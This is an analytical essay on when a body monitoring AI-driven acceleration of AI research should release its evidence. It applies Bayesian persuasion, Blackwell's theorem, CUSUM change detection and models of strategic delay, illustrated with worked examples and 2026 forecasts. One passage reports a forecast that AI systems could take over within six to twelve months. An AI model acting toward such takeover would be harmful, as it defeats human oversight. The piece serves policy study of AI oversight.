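# When to release evidence of AI acceleration: dynamic information design and the cost of delay

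## What the monitor decides, and the ideas the decision rests on

Dynamic information design is the part of economic theory that deals with what to tell a decision-maker and when. Its usual examples are a company choosing when to show investors its finances, or a prosecutor running an investigation in front of a jury. Anyone who finds evidence of AI acceleration faces the same choice. AI acceleration is a rise in the rate of AI progress caused by AI doing or speeding up AI research. Governments and developers may have little time to respond if the evidence is right, but they may take costly steps for nothing if it is wrong.

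A monitor is a body that gathers evidence of AI acceleration and decides what to tell others and when. It could be a government institute, an auditor, a developer's own safety staff or an independent group such as METR. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five large AI companies and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before.

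### The evidence and who holds it

The most familiar evidence is the trend over time in scores on tests of programming or machine-learning research. An upward bend suggests faster progress, but a line through released models can miss it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress was steady apart from one sudden jump. That argument fails once the unreleased models are added to the chart, so whoever has their scores can see the bend before anyone else.

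A monitor can't tell from a bend alone what caused it, and the cause may simply be bigger training runs. To find out, the monitor needs records from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures, most of which a developer would have to collect. Some are surveys in which researchers estimate how many hours a week AI tools save them or how much faster a given task goes. Others come from logs and accounts. If a company's own AI agents use a growing amount of computing power relative to its customers, the company is probably handing more of its research to AI. Automation should also raise computing costs as a share of research spending, though a large training run has the same effect. Headcount is harder to interpret because automation may eventually shrink research teams, but people can become more valuable shortly before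 full automation, so a growing headcount does little to rule out automation.

The developer therefore holds most of the relevant evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public material: internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. Outsiders have to use proxies such as revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, without either company's growth having to accelerate.

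Many people might act on the evidence. A government might impose reporting duties or require some minimum of human involvement in AI research. A developer might hire more reviewers or hold back a model. Rival developers, investors and voters read the same publications. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag because they record automation that has already happened, so by the time a worrying trend appears, the chance to intervene may have narrowed considerably.

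### Four release policies

Suppose a monitor receives scores for unreleased models in January, a staff survey in February and compute records in March. It can choose among four broad policies.

| Policy | What the monitor does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Releases each piece of evidence as soon as it is ready | Three publications, in January, February and March |
| Hold | Keeps everything back until a chosen date or event | Nothing until the developer launches its next model |
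| Batch | Collects evidence and publishes it together at set intervals | One quarterly report on 31 March |
| Gradual release | Publishes in several steps, each of which moves beliefs part of the way | In April, that progress has sped up; in May, by how much; in June, how much of it AI explains |

Publishing evidence as soon as it arrives can resemble gradual release, since evidence tends to arrive piecemeal. The difference is that in a gradual release, the monitor already has evidence it hasn't published.

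### Beliefs and the averaging rule

Theorists call the party that controls information the sender and the party that acts on it the receiver. A monitor is often both, since it receives information when a developer opens its records and sends information when it publishes. The receiver's prior belief is the probability it gives a claim before seeing a report, and its posterior belief is the probability it gives the claim afterwards. A Bayesian receiver updates its belief according to how much more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

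This puts a tight limit on what a report can do. Take a minister who gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI is speeding up progress at some developer. A report is on its way, and it has one chance in four of lifting that belief to 60%. The other three times in four it must lower the belief, to about 6.7%. Whole numbers make the reason plain. Imagine 60 developers about which the minister knows equally little. A prior of 20% means that acceleration is real at 12 of them. The alarming report appears for a quarter of the 60, which is 15, and a posterior of 60% means that acceleration is real at 9 of those 15. That leaves 3 real cases among the other 45, or 6.7%. As an equation:

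0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 6.7% ≈ 20%

If a report s arrives with probability P(s) and leaves the receiver with belief μ(s), the sum of P(s) × μ(s) over all possible reports equals the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible" and prove the converse, that some report produces any such distribution. The rule also holds over time, so a minister who expects, on average, to be more worried next month should already be more worried today. A release schedule therefore can't change what a Bayesian receiver expects to believe, only how much the receiver knows by a given date and whether there is still time to use it.

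That average is based on the receiver's own probabilities, though. In the example, the report is alarming 75% of the time when acceleration is real (9 cases in 12) and 12.5% of the time when it is not (6 in 48). A monitor that has already seen some of the evidence and thinks acceleration is 50% likely will expect an alarming report about 44% of the time, while the minister expects one 25% of the time. The monitor will therefore expect publication to raise the minister's belief from 20% to 30% on average. So a monitor can sincerely expect its report to worry people who have no reason to expect that themselves.

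The calculations also assume that the receiver knows how the sender decides what to publish. Silence on the due date lowers the minister's belief from 20% to 6.7% if the minister knows that the monitor publishes every alarming result and no others, but leaves it at 20% if the minister doesn't know a report was due. This is why commitment, a sender's ability to bind itself now to what it will disclose later, matters so much in the theory. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real examples of commitment. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, and American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused.

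### Persuasion without lying

Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of Bayesian persuasion shows how much a sender can gain within these limits. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, while a judge wants the just verdict and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with a less precise investigation, which incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then occurs 60% of the time and raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 50%, just enough to convict, so half of those convicted are innocent. In the other 40% of cases, the judge is certain of innocence and acquits. The average posterior is still 30%. The prosecutor achieves this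 while reporting every result truthfully to a judge who knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

That model is static, with one report from the sender and one action by the receiver. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) adds time to the same courtroom example. The jury would rather not wait, its verdict is final, and the prosecutor may gain from a longer trial. Information that leaves the jury only just willing to convict gives it no reason to wait, so the prosecutor has to offer more information than persuasion alone would require. The sender can therefore use the prospect of a later report to influence when the receiver acts. The paper also proves that, in problems of this kind, there is always an optimal plan that the sender would still want to follow at every later stage, so the sender does not need to commit far in advance.

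### Why early publication is the baseline

Unlike the prosecutor, a monitor may want what the receiver wants. If it does, and there is only one receiver, who is rational and free to use or ignore whatever it hears, then getting the evidence earlier never makes that receiver worse off. If the report is published immediately, the minister can put it in a drawer and open it on the day the hold would have ended, so the minister can still do anything a hold would have allowed. Immediate publication therefore only adds options, which cannot hurt a receiver who chooses well among them. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) give the general result that information never has negative value for a decision-maker who maximises expected utility, since they can ignore information that does not improve the decision.

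This rests on a theorem from the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where an experiment is any source whose results depend on the truth. One experiment is a garbling of another if you can produce it by adding noise to the other's results. Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as useful as a second to every decision-maker, whatever the decision, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes. Silence is the extreme garbling, since it is all noise. Until a hold ends or a quarterly report falls due, the receiver has a garbled version of what immediate publication would have supplied.

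In an invented example, the minister has a response that costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100 if acceleration is real. The response is worth ordering only when the minister's belief that acceleration is real exceeds 30%. With no report, the belief stays at 20%, the minister does nothing, and the expected loss is 20. With the report, the minister responds one time in four, at an average cost of 7.5, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves an expected loss of 5 from the cases the report missed. The total is 12.5, so the report is worth 7.5, but only while the response can still work. If the alarming version of the report had raised the belief only to 28%, the report would have been worth nothing, because the minister would have done nothing either way, and delaying it would have done no harm.

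Kamenica and Gentzkow's results support the same conclusion. They show that full disclosure is best for a sender whose payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, which means roughly that the sender gains when beliefs spread out. The payoff is always convex when the sender and receiver share the same aims. The expected payoff from each possible action is a straight line in the belief, so the payoff from always picking the best action follows the upper edge of those lines, which can only bend upward.

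### Candidate reasons for delay

A monitor that wants to delay therefore has to say which of these conditions fails.

The sender and the receiver of evidence may have different aims. A monitor that expects a government to respond too harshly or too weakly can gain by influencing what the government believes. So can a developer. Chan and colleagues mention that companies might understate how far they have automated their research, for fear of government intervention. The sender benefits from this influence, but the receiver may get nothing from it. In the courtroom example, the judge reaches the just verdict 70% of the time, the same rate as acquitting everyone without an investigation.

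Some responses are hard to reverse. A government that shuts down a research programme may not be able to restart it, so waiting for better evidence first has value. That alone does not justify holding the report, because a receiver who understands the value of waiting can read the report and still wait. The monitor must also believe that the receiver would act too soon. That worry is reasonable. Chan and colleagues think rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty measures, such as restrictions on AI development that are too broad or unenforceable.

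Receivers also react to one another. As Sato and Shimizu point out, Blackwell's ranking applies to a single decision-maker. When there are several, more information is no longer guaranteed to help. Suppose two developers would each rather go slowly as long as the other does. Evidence that one of them is accelerating could lead the other to cut its safety testing to keep up, and the first to do the same in response. Each makes a sensible choice given what it has learned, but both may end up worse off than if neither had learned it. Economists can analyze such cases with the framework in Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design*, which covers both Bayesian persuasion and communication in games.

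Limited attention weakens the assumption that a receiver can ignore a report without effort. An office that gets a weekly bulletin has to read each one to find out whether it matters, and may stop reading before an important one arrives. This favours batching over a hold. The evidence also suits batching, because Chan and colleagues consider their measures most useful in combination. For example, a rise in AI's role in high-stakes decisions is more significant if defects in AI-written work are rising too.

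Early evidence may be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Output figures can also mislead. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that more code does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because non-coding work can become the bottleneck. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that even METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks were treated.

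A Bayesian receiver gives weak evidence little weight and loses nothing by hearing it, so unreliability is no reason to wait. Actual receivers may give it too much or too little weight. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that people who underreact are never worse off with some information than with none, but people who overreact may abandon the best course of action and lose heavily. For example, if a report warrants a belief of 25% and the minister jumps to 40%, the minister spends 30 to avoid an expected loss of 25.

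The last candidate reason for delay is that the evidence would itself help others accelerate. A record of which experiments worked at a leading developer is good evidence of acceleration, but it also shows competitors which experiments to run. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The harm depends mainly on who reads the evidence, though, and a monitor can often choose the readers. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys and benchmark scores as low in sensitivity, and how a company divides its computing power as high. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the sensitive measures, possibly as industry-wide totals. Delay helps only to the extent that the content goes stale, and the warning ages in the meantime. A training method worth copying in March may be common knowledge by December, when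 the warning would be nine months old.

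## How to estimate what a delay costs

A nine-month-old warning is still useful only if enough time remains to respond to it. The response window is the time from now until a response can no longer be effective. The lead time is how long a receiver needs to put a response in force after learning of the evidence. The slack is the response window minus the lead time, and it is the longest delay that can still leave enough time for a response. If a reporting rule has to be in force within 40 weeks and a government needs 30 weeks to introduce it, the slack is 10 weeks.

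### Where the time goes

Five stages separate a change of pace at a developer from a response to it.

| Stage | Begins when | Ends when | Weeks in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The pace of progress changes | The monitor's data show a change | 12 |
| Verification | The data show a change | The monitor has checked its size and cause | 11 |
| Owner's review | The developer receives a draft | The two sides settle what can come out | 3 |
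| Publication | The text is final | Receivers have read it | 1 |
| Lead time | Receivers have read it | A response is in force | 26 |

The 11 weeks for verification is the time METR spent at Anthropic. According to Lorica, a small team there examined performance data, computing records, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The other numbers are invented. In this example, the government learns nothing for 27 weeks and has a response in force after 53. Even checking a developer's own written case can take months. Anthropic's risk report dates from February 2026, and METR published its review on 8 May.

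The developer reviews the report before publication because the evidence comes from its confidential records. In the Anthropic assessment, the company could redact anything non-public, but METR kept the right to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether the findings depended significantly on it. A monitor with that right can publish a report with gaps instead of waiting for agreement on every item. It may still have to negotiate how to describe the gaps, since METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

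By the time a monitor decides whether to publish, detection has already taken 12 weeks of the window, so slow detection is a reason to hurry the later stages. Some stages can also overlap. A developer can review chapters as the monitor writes them, and a government can draft an order before the report arrives.

### How long detection takes

Statisticians call the first stage quickest change detection. An observer watches a stream of numbers whose pattern may shift at an unknown date, and wants to notice soon after the shift without raising many false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the subject to factory quality control. Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. They can be very slow to catch small faults because they ignore earlier measurements. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the measurements,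 a method now called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

For each new observation, the monitor calculates how many times more likely it would be at the new pace than at the old one, and takes the logarithm. The monitor adds the result to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a change would raise the average score by half a standard deviation. A score equal to the old average then subtracts 0.125 from the total, and a score equal to the new average adds 0.125. Each score is weak evidence by itself, but the total drifts upward after a real change.

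Shiryaev treated the date of the change as random, with the same small chance of a change in every period. The best rule is to raise the alarm once the posterior probability of a change crosses a fixed level, much as the minister in the earlier example acts once the belief in acceleration exceeds 30%. In 1971, Lorden assumed nothing about the date. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, no rule gives the shortest delay for every possible date, so Lorden looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay among those that keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Lorden proved that CUSUM is nearly optimal by this standard when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal.

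For very rare false alarms, the average delay is roughly

ln(observations between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

The information per observation is the average amount each observation adds to the running total after the change. For scores that follow a bell curve, it is half the square of the shift, with the shift measured in standard deviations. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.125. If the monitor accepts one false alarm per 100 observations, the delay is the natural log of 100, about 4.6, divided by 0.125, or about 37 observations.

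The actual delay is much shorter. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) computed it directly in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Observations between false alarms | Delay from the formula | Computed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 36.8 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 55.3 | 30.6 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 73.7 | 48.6 |
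| 1.0 | 100 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

The formula overestimates the delay mainly because it assumes a needlessly cautious threshold. It has the monitor wait until the evidence favours a change by a factor of 100, whereas Moustakides and colleagues found that a factor of about 9 is enough to keep false alarms to one in 100 observations. The formula is better at estimating how much delay extra caution adds. It predicts about 18 more observations for each tenfold cut in false alarms, and the computed increases for the smaller shift are 16 and 18.

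Fourteen observations take 14 weeks if the monitor gets a new score every week, and more than a year if it gets scores only from monthly model releases. Access to unreleased models can therefore shorten detection by supplying scores more often. More frequent scores also cause more false alarms per year. At a rate of one per 100 observations, a false alarm occurs about every two years with weekly scores and about every eight years with monthly ones.

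Real benchmark scores fit these assumptions poorly, because successive models from one company resemble each other and nobody knows beforehand how large the change will be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested a different detector on simulated benchmark results. The detector combines many benchmarks into one capability score and looks for a bend in the trend among the best models. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while the size of the acceleration made little difference. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the detector still reported one 38% of the time on average.

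Even if such a detector never misses a real acceleration, a minister who thinks acceleration is 20% likely should raise that estimate only to about 40% after a positive result. Checking the data repeatedly can produce more false alarms. The paper therefore recommends using the method to flag cases that deserve investigation.

On real data, the detector found that progress had been 1.95 times as fast since April 2024, just under the paper's threshold of 2. That result appeared in December 2025, about 20 months after the bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed none, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, the apparent cause of the acceleration. Reasoning models can speed up progress without AI doing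 any of the research, so this bend may not have been AI acceleration.

### When to stop checking and publish

Each further week of checking makes a report easier to interpret but uses up slack. Let q(d) be the chance that receivers draw the right conclusion from a report that comes out after d weeks, and let s(d) be the chance that a response begun at that point can still take effect in time. If the report is useful only when both happen, and the two are independent, its value is proportional to

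q(d) × s(d)

Another week of checking is worthwhile as long as it raises q by a larger percentage than it lowers s. To test this, the monitor compares q′/q, where q′ is the weekly increase in q, with the weekly risk that it will become too late to respond.

If the window has a constant 4% risk of closing each week, the monitor should hold only while q is growing by more than 4% a week. The lead time doesn't change this. A long lead time makes any report less likely to succeed, but it reduces the value of publishing today and of publishing next month by the same proportion.

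The lead time does matter when there is a latest possible closing date. Suppose the window is equally likely to close at any point in the next W weeks, and the lead time is L weeks. A response begun after d weeks works only if the window closes later than week d + L, which has a probability of (W − L − d)/W. The monitor should therefore hold only while

q′/q > 1/(W − L − d)

W − L is the slack if the window closes as late as possible, and W − L − d is how much of that slack remains. To justify a hold, q must be growing by more than 5% a week when 20 weeks remain, and by more than 20% a week when 5 weeks remain.

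As an illustration, take q(d) = 1 − 0.5e^(−d/4). Receivers have an even chance of reading an immediate report correctly, and each week of checking cuts the chance of a misreading by about 22%. The best hold is then the value of d that solves

d + 8e^(d/4) − 4 = W − L

| Slack (W − L) | Best hold | Chance of a correct reading | Gain over publishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 84% | 39% |
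| 10 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 67% | 12% |
| 4 weeks or less | None | 50% | None |

The curve is made up, and a monitor would have to estimate its own curve, perhaps by testing drafts on officials. But the example shows how quickly holding too long cancels the gain. With 26 weeks of slack, waiting 13 weeks for a quarterly report is slightly worse than publishing immediately. With 10 weeks of slack, holding for 4.6 weeks is about 9% worse than publishing immediately.

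*Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, a machine-learning paper, studies a similar problem in which a decision-maker pays for each observation while an adverse event may cut the decision short. Under the best policy, each observation determines when to take the next one. The wait between them balances how far new information shifts beliefs against the chance that the event happens in the meantime. After every check, a monitor could likewise set a date for its next decision, which is safer than planning to publish when the work is ready.

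### Publishing now and revising later

So far the monitor publishes only once. Suppose it can publish now and issue a revised report after d weeks. If receivers read the first report correctly, they start responding immediately. If they misread it, the revision may put them right, and they start d weeks late. Counting a response in time as worth 1, and writing c for the cost of the revision, the value of this plan is

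q(0)s(0) + [q(d) − q(0)]s(d) − c

A hold of the same length is worth q(d)s(d). The advantage of publishing now is the difference between them:

q(0)[s(0) − s(d)] − c

Waiting never makes the window more likely to be open, so the first term can't be negative. If revision has no downside, publishing now is at least as good as any delay.

In the example, suppose the window closes at some point in the next 52 weeks and the lead time is 26 weeks. Holding the evidence for 4.6 weeks is worth about 0.35, while publishing now and revising after 4.6 weeks is worth about 0.39 before subtracting the cost of revision. Publishing now is therefore better if revision costs less than about 4% of the value of a timely response.

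A monitor can reduce that cost by labelling the first report as provisional and giving a range. The cost is higher if receivers keep relying on the first version or stop trusting a monitor that corrects itself, and it can be very high if they have already done something they can't undo.

### Converting weeks into progress

If the window closes when AI systems reach a certain level of capability, the monitor also has to convert weeks of delay into progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and at that pace a 10-week delay allows as much progress as 20 weeks did before. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times the former pace when the analysis includes models from other labs, which would make the same delay equivalent to 14 weeks. The monitor should use the whole increase in pace, including any part that AI didn't cause, because the cause doesn't affect when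 the models reach the critical level.

When progress is still accelerating, the amount made during a delay grows faster than the length of the delay. If progress starts at twice the old pace and its speed doubles every 26 weeks, a 10-week delay contains about 23 weeks of progress at the old pace, and a 26-week delay contains about 75.

When AI progress speeds up, slack shrinks by a larger proportion than the window. Suppose the window would close within 52 weeks at the old pace and a response takes 20 weeks, leaving up to 32 weeks of slack. Doubling the pace cuts the window to 26 weeks, but the government works no faster, so the slack falls to at most 6 weeks. With the same curve for q as before, the best time to hold the evidence drops from more than five weeks to less than one.

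### How long the window might be

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing surge in AI progress, help a monitor roughly estimate the window. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, described such a surge. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of that scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The term roughly means a system that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. Before METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of such a system before 2029.

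Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the window could be shorter than a year. Capability depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If AI has doubled the overall pace by improving algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Those improvements depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, effective research work must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first and sustaining the faster pace takes more and more work. Anthropic staff informally reported about a twelvefold increase. If better models keep speeding up the researchers who build them, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

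The main question is whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra's own point about easy discoveries counts against this, because AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady, and has to grow faster than the difficulty for the pace to increase. Naam (2026) argued the sceptic's side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR published its estimate.

Other forecasts from November 2026 range from months to several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible. Some recent forecasts have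 underestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

These forecasts also give dates for different events, and which event matters depends on the response. A limit on automated AI research has to come before the research is fully automated, while a rule about AI-designed materials may still work years later. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) argues that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk concerns how long the physical effects take to follow. Many people who expect human-level AI soon also expect it to transform the physical world slowly. Cotra suggests measuring the difference by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI did the intellectual work. A monitor that expects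 that number to stay near one can allow more time for responses to physical technology, but not for responses aimed at AI research.

### How long responses take

Lead times depend heavily on whether someone already has the power to act. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The law entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024, and most of its duties started later still. Italy's data protection authority already had powers under privacy law, and on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data leak at ChatGPT, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. A company can act even faster on its own product. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it.

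Those companies and regulators were reacting to visible faults. People may have to agree that acceleration is happening before they can respond to it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Counting expected progress can shorten the lead time, since the company can act before the measurements are in, but someone still has to judge that the threshold applies. In early November 2026 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it had already met it.

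A law begun in November 2026 that took as long as the AI Act would enter into force in early 2030. That is far too late if Christiano is right and close to the limit if Patel is right. An order under existing powers could still leave months of slack in either case. A monitor therefore needs to estimate slack separately for each response it hopes to inform.

When forecasts disagree, the monitor should average the chances that the window will still be open, not the lengths of the windows. Suppose a response takes 26 weeks, and the monitor gives equal weight to two forecasts. In one, the window closes at some point in the next 36 weeks, which leaves at most 10 weeks of slack. In the other, it closes at some point in the next 126 weeks, which leaves at most 100. The average of these two slack figures is 55 weeks, which would suggest a hold of about 7.5 weeks with the same curve for q. Averaging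 the chances gives about 5.1 weeks, because each week of delay uses up a much larger share of the short window than of the long one.

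## When holding evidence back changes the response

So far, a delay has affected only whether a response is timely and correct. But receivers who know that more evidence is coming may change what they do today. A minister about to order a costly response may put it off until the report comes out. A developer could use this effect to postpone regulation, and a monitor to prevent a hasty response.

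In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) work out how far this influence extends. Their main example is a drug company that designs and times its trials to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to leave a drug on the market.

### The receiver's option

The receiver has a real option, which is the right to take a costly, irreversible action now or later. The payoff from acting is

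θX − C

X is public and drifts at random, much as a share price does. θ is hidden and either high or low. Neither side knows θ at the start, and both assign the same probability to its being high. For AI, X might measure how capable the released models are, and θ might be high if acceleration will last. A restriction on AI research is then most valuable when models are already powerful and progress will keep speeding up.

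C is the cost of acting, and the sender and receiver disagree only about its size. A sender whose cost is higher than the receiver's wants the action later, at a higher X, while one whose cost is lower wants it sooner.

At each moment, X moves, the sender may run a test of θ, and the receiver then acts or waits. The sender chooses how precise the test is but can't hide the result or commit in advance to running a particular test later.

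If there were no tests at all, the receiver would act once

X × (expected θ) ≥ β/(β − 1) × C

where β is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and on how X moves. The receiver therefore waits until the benefit exceeds the cost by some margin, because X might fall after an action that nobody can undo. With a discount rate of 5% a year, no trend in X and volatility of 20% a year, the benefit has to be about 1.9 times the cost. With volatility of 40%, it has to be about 3.3 times.

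### What a promise of the truth can buy

A simpler example, with X fixed, shows what the sender can do. The minister's payoff from acting is +1 if acceleration is sustained and −1 if it is not. The minister thinks acceleration is 60% likely to be sustained, so the expected payoff from acting now is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A payoff next month is worth 0.9 times the same payoff today.

Suppose a developer promises to reveal the truth in n months. The minister can wait and then act only if acceleration is sustained, which is worth 0.9ⁿ × 0.6. That is at least 0.2 for any n up to 10, so the promise can keep the minister waiting for 10 months.

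If there is also a 20% risk each month that the response window closes, each month of waiting multiplies the payoff by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Waiting three months is then worth 0.22 and waiting four months only 0.16, so the longest wait falls to three months. As before, the lead time makes no difference when the risk is constant.

A 10-month wait is worth 0.21 to the minister, barely more than the 0.2 from acting immediately and far less than the 0.6 from learning the truth immediately. The developer has gained time by using up nearly all the value the information had for the minister.

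Orlov and colleagues prove that a sender who wants delay and can commit does best by staying silent until X reaches a level fixed in advance, and then revealing θ completely. The sender stays silent at first because early information could only trigger early action, and reveals everything at the end because a more informative report gives the receiver more reason to wait. If the receiver is willing to wait until the sender itself would want action, the sender discloses at that point. Otherwise, it discloses at the latest point the receiver will accept.

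### Why the promise may not be credible

Suppose that in month 10 the developer still wants no restriction, whatever the truth. Revealing everything would lead to action 60% of the time. The developer can lower that chance by using a vaguer test that identifies only a third of the real cases.

In 100 cases like this one, acceleration is sustained in 60. The vague test identifies 20 of those 60 but does not distinguish among the remaining 80 cases, 40 of which also have sustained acceleration. In those 80, the minister believes there is a 50% chance that acceleration is sustained, so acting has an average payoff of zero and the minister can just as well wait. With the vague test, the minister therefore acts only 20% of the time.

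A minister who foresees this expects only 0.9¹⁰ × 0.2 = 0.07 from waiting, and so acts today. To prevent that, the developer has to run the vague test today. Orlov and colleagues call this pipetting, which means that whenever the receiver is about to act, the sender releases just enough information to make the receiver likely to wait.

Pipetting reduces the chance of immediate action from 100% to 20%. The minister's average payoff is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, the same as with no information. The test can't raise this payoff because acting is still one of the minister's best choices after either result. Of the 60 real cases, 40 get no response.

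How much delay the developer can obtain depends on how confident the minister already is.

| Minister's belief | Longest wait for the truth | Longest wait with a 20% monthly risk | Chance of immediate action with pipetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 16 months | 5 months | 10% |
| 60% | 10 months | 3 months | 20% |
| 75% | 3 months | 1 month | 50% |
| 90% | 1 month | None | 80% |

The developer has the most influence over a minister who is only just willing to act, because a minister who is already 90% sure has little to learn from waiting.

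### When the two sides nearly agree

The promise becomes credible if the developer will want to disclose the truth when the disclosure is due. Suppose the developer agrees that sustained acceleration justifies a restriction, but only from month 6, after it has launched a model. The minister is willing to wait until then, and at month 6 the developer has no reason to break its promise. Waiting is worth 0.32 to the minister, so both sides do better than they would with no information.

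Now suppose the developer would accept a restriction only from month 14. Waiting until then is worth 0.14 to the minister, who would rather act now. The developer can respond with a test that has an 8% chance of revealing immediately that acceleration is sustained. If it doesn't, the minister's belief falls from 60% to about 56%, which is just low enough to make waiting until month 14 worthwhile. With this test, the minister's average payoff is back to 0.2.

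Orlov and colleagues find the same pattern when X moves. The sender reveals θ once X is high enough that the sender itself would want action if θ were high. A receiver who thinks high θ is unlikely enough waits for this, even after X has passed the point where it would have acted without the prospect of a test. A more worried receiver won't wait, so the sender stays silent until that receiver is about to act and then starts "pipetting", or running small tests that each either reveal that θ is high, in which case the receiver acts, or slightly lower the receiver's belief that it is. If no test reveals high θ, this belief keeps falling as X rises, until the receiver is willing to wait for full disclosure. An outside observer may therefore see a run of inconclusive, mildly reassuring results, then a long silence, then a conclusive test.

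The receiver waits over a wider range of beliefs when there is closer agreement about costs, a larger gap between high and low θ, or greater volatility in X. A larger gap makes the eventual disclosure more valuable, and greater volatility brings X to the disclosure point sooner. The paper proves the volatility result for the case where low θ is zero. That result is less comforting for AI, since fast progress could also close the response window sooner.

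If the hidden state θ can lie anywhere in a range, rather than taking only two values, a sender that wants delay discloses the highest values first. For AI, the sender would disclose the strongest accelerations first and keep the milder ones hidden longer.

### Senders who want action sooner

A monitor may instead think that governments are too slow. Suppose the minister thinks acceleration is 40% likely and won't act without new evidence. The monitor could run a vague test that has an 80% chance of raising this belief to 50% and otherwise rules acceleration out. If the minister acts whenever acting is no worse than doing nothing, the test leads to action 80% of the time, while revealing the full truth would lead to action only 40% of the time.

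The vague test works only if the monitor can commit to saying nothing more. At a belief of 50%, acting is worth nothing on average, while learning the truth a month later is worth 0.45, so a minister who expects a better report next month will wait for it. The monitor then has to release more to get the minister to act, but the minister expects this and waits for the extra evidence too. In the equilibrium that Orlov and colleagues describe, the sender discloses everything at the start. They compare this to the Coase conjecture, in which a seller who can't promise to keep prices high tomorrow has to cut them today.

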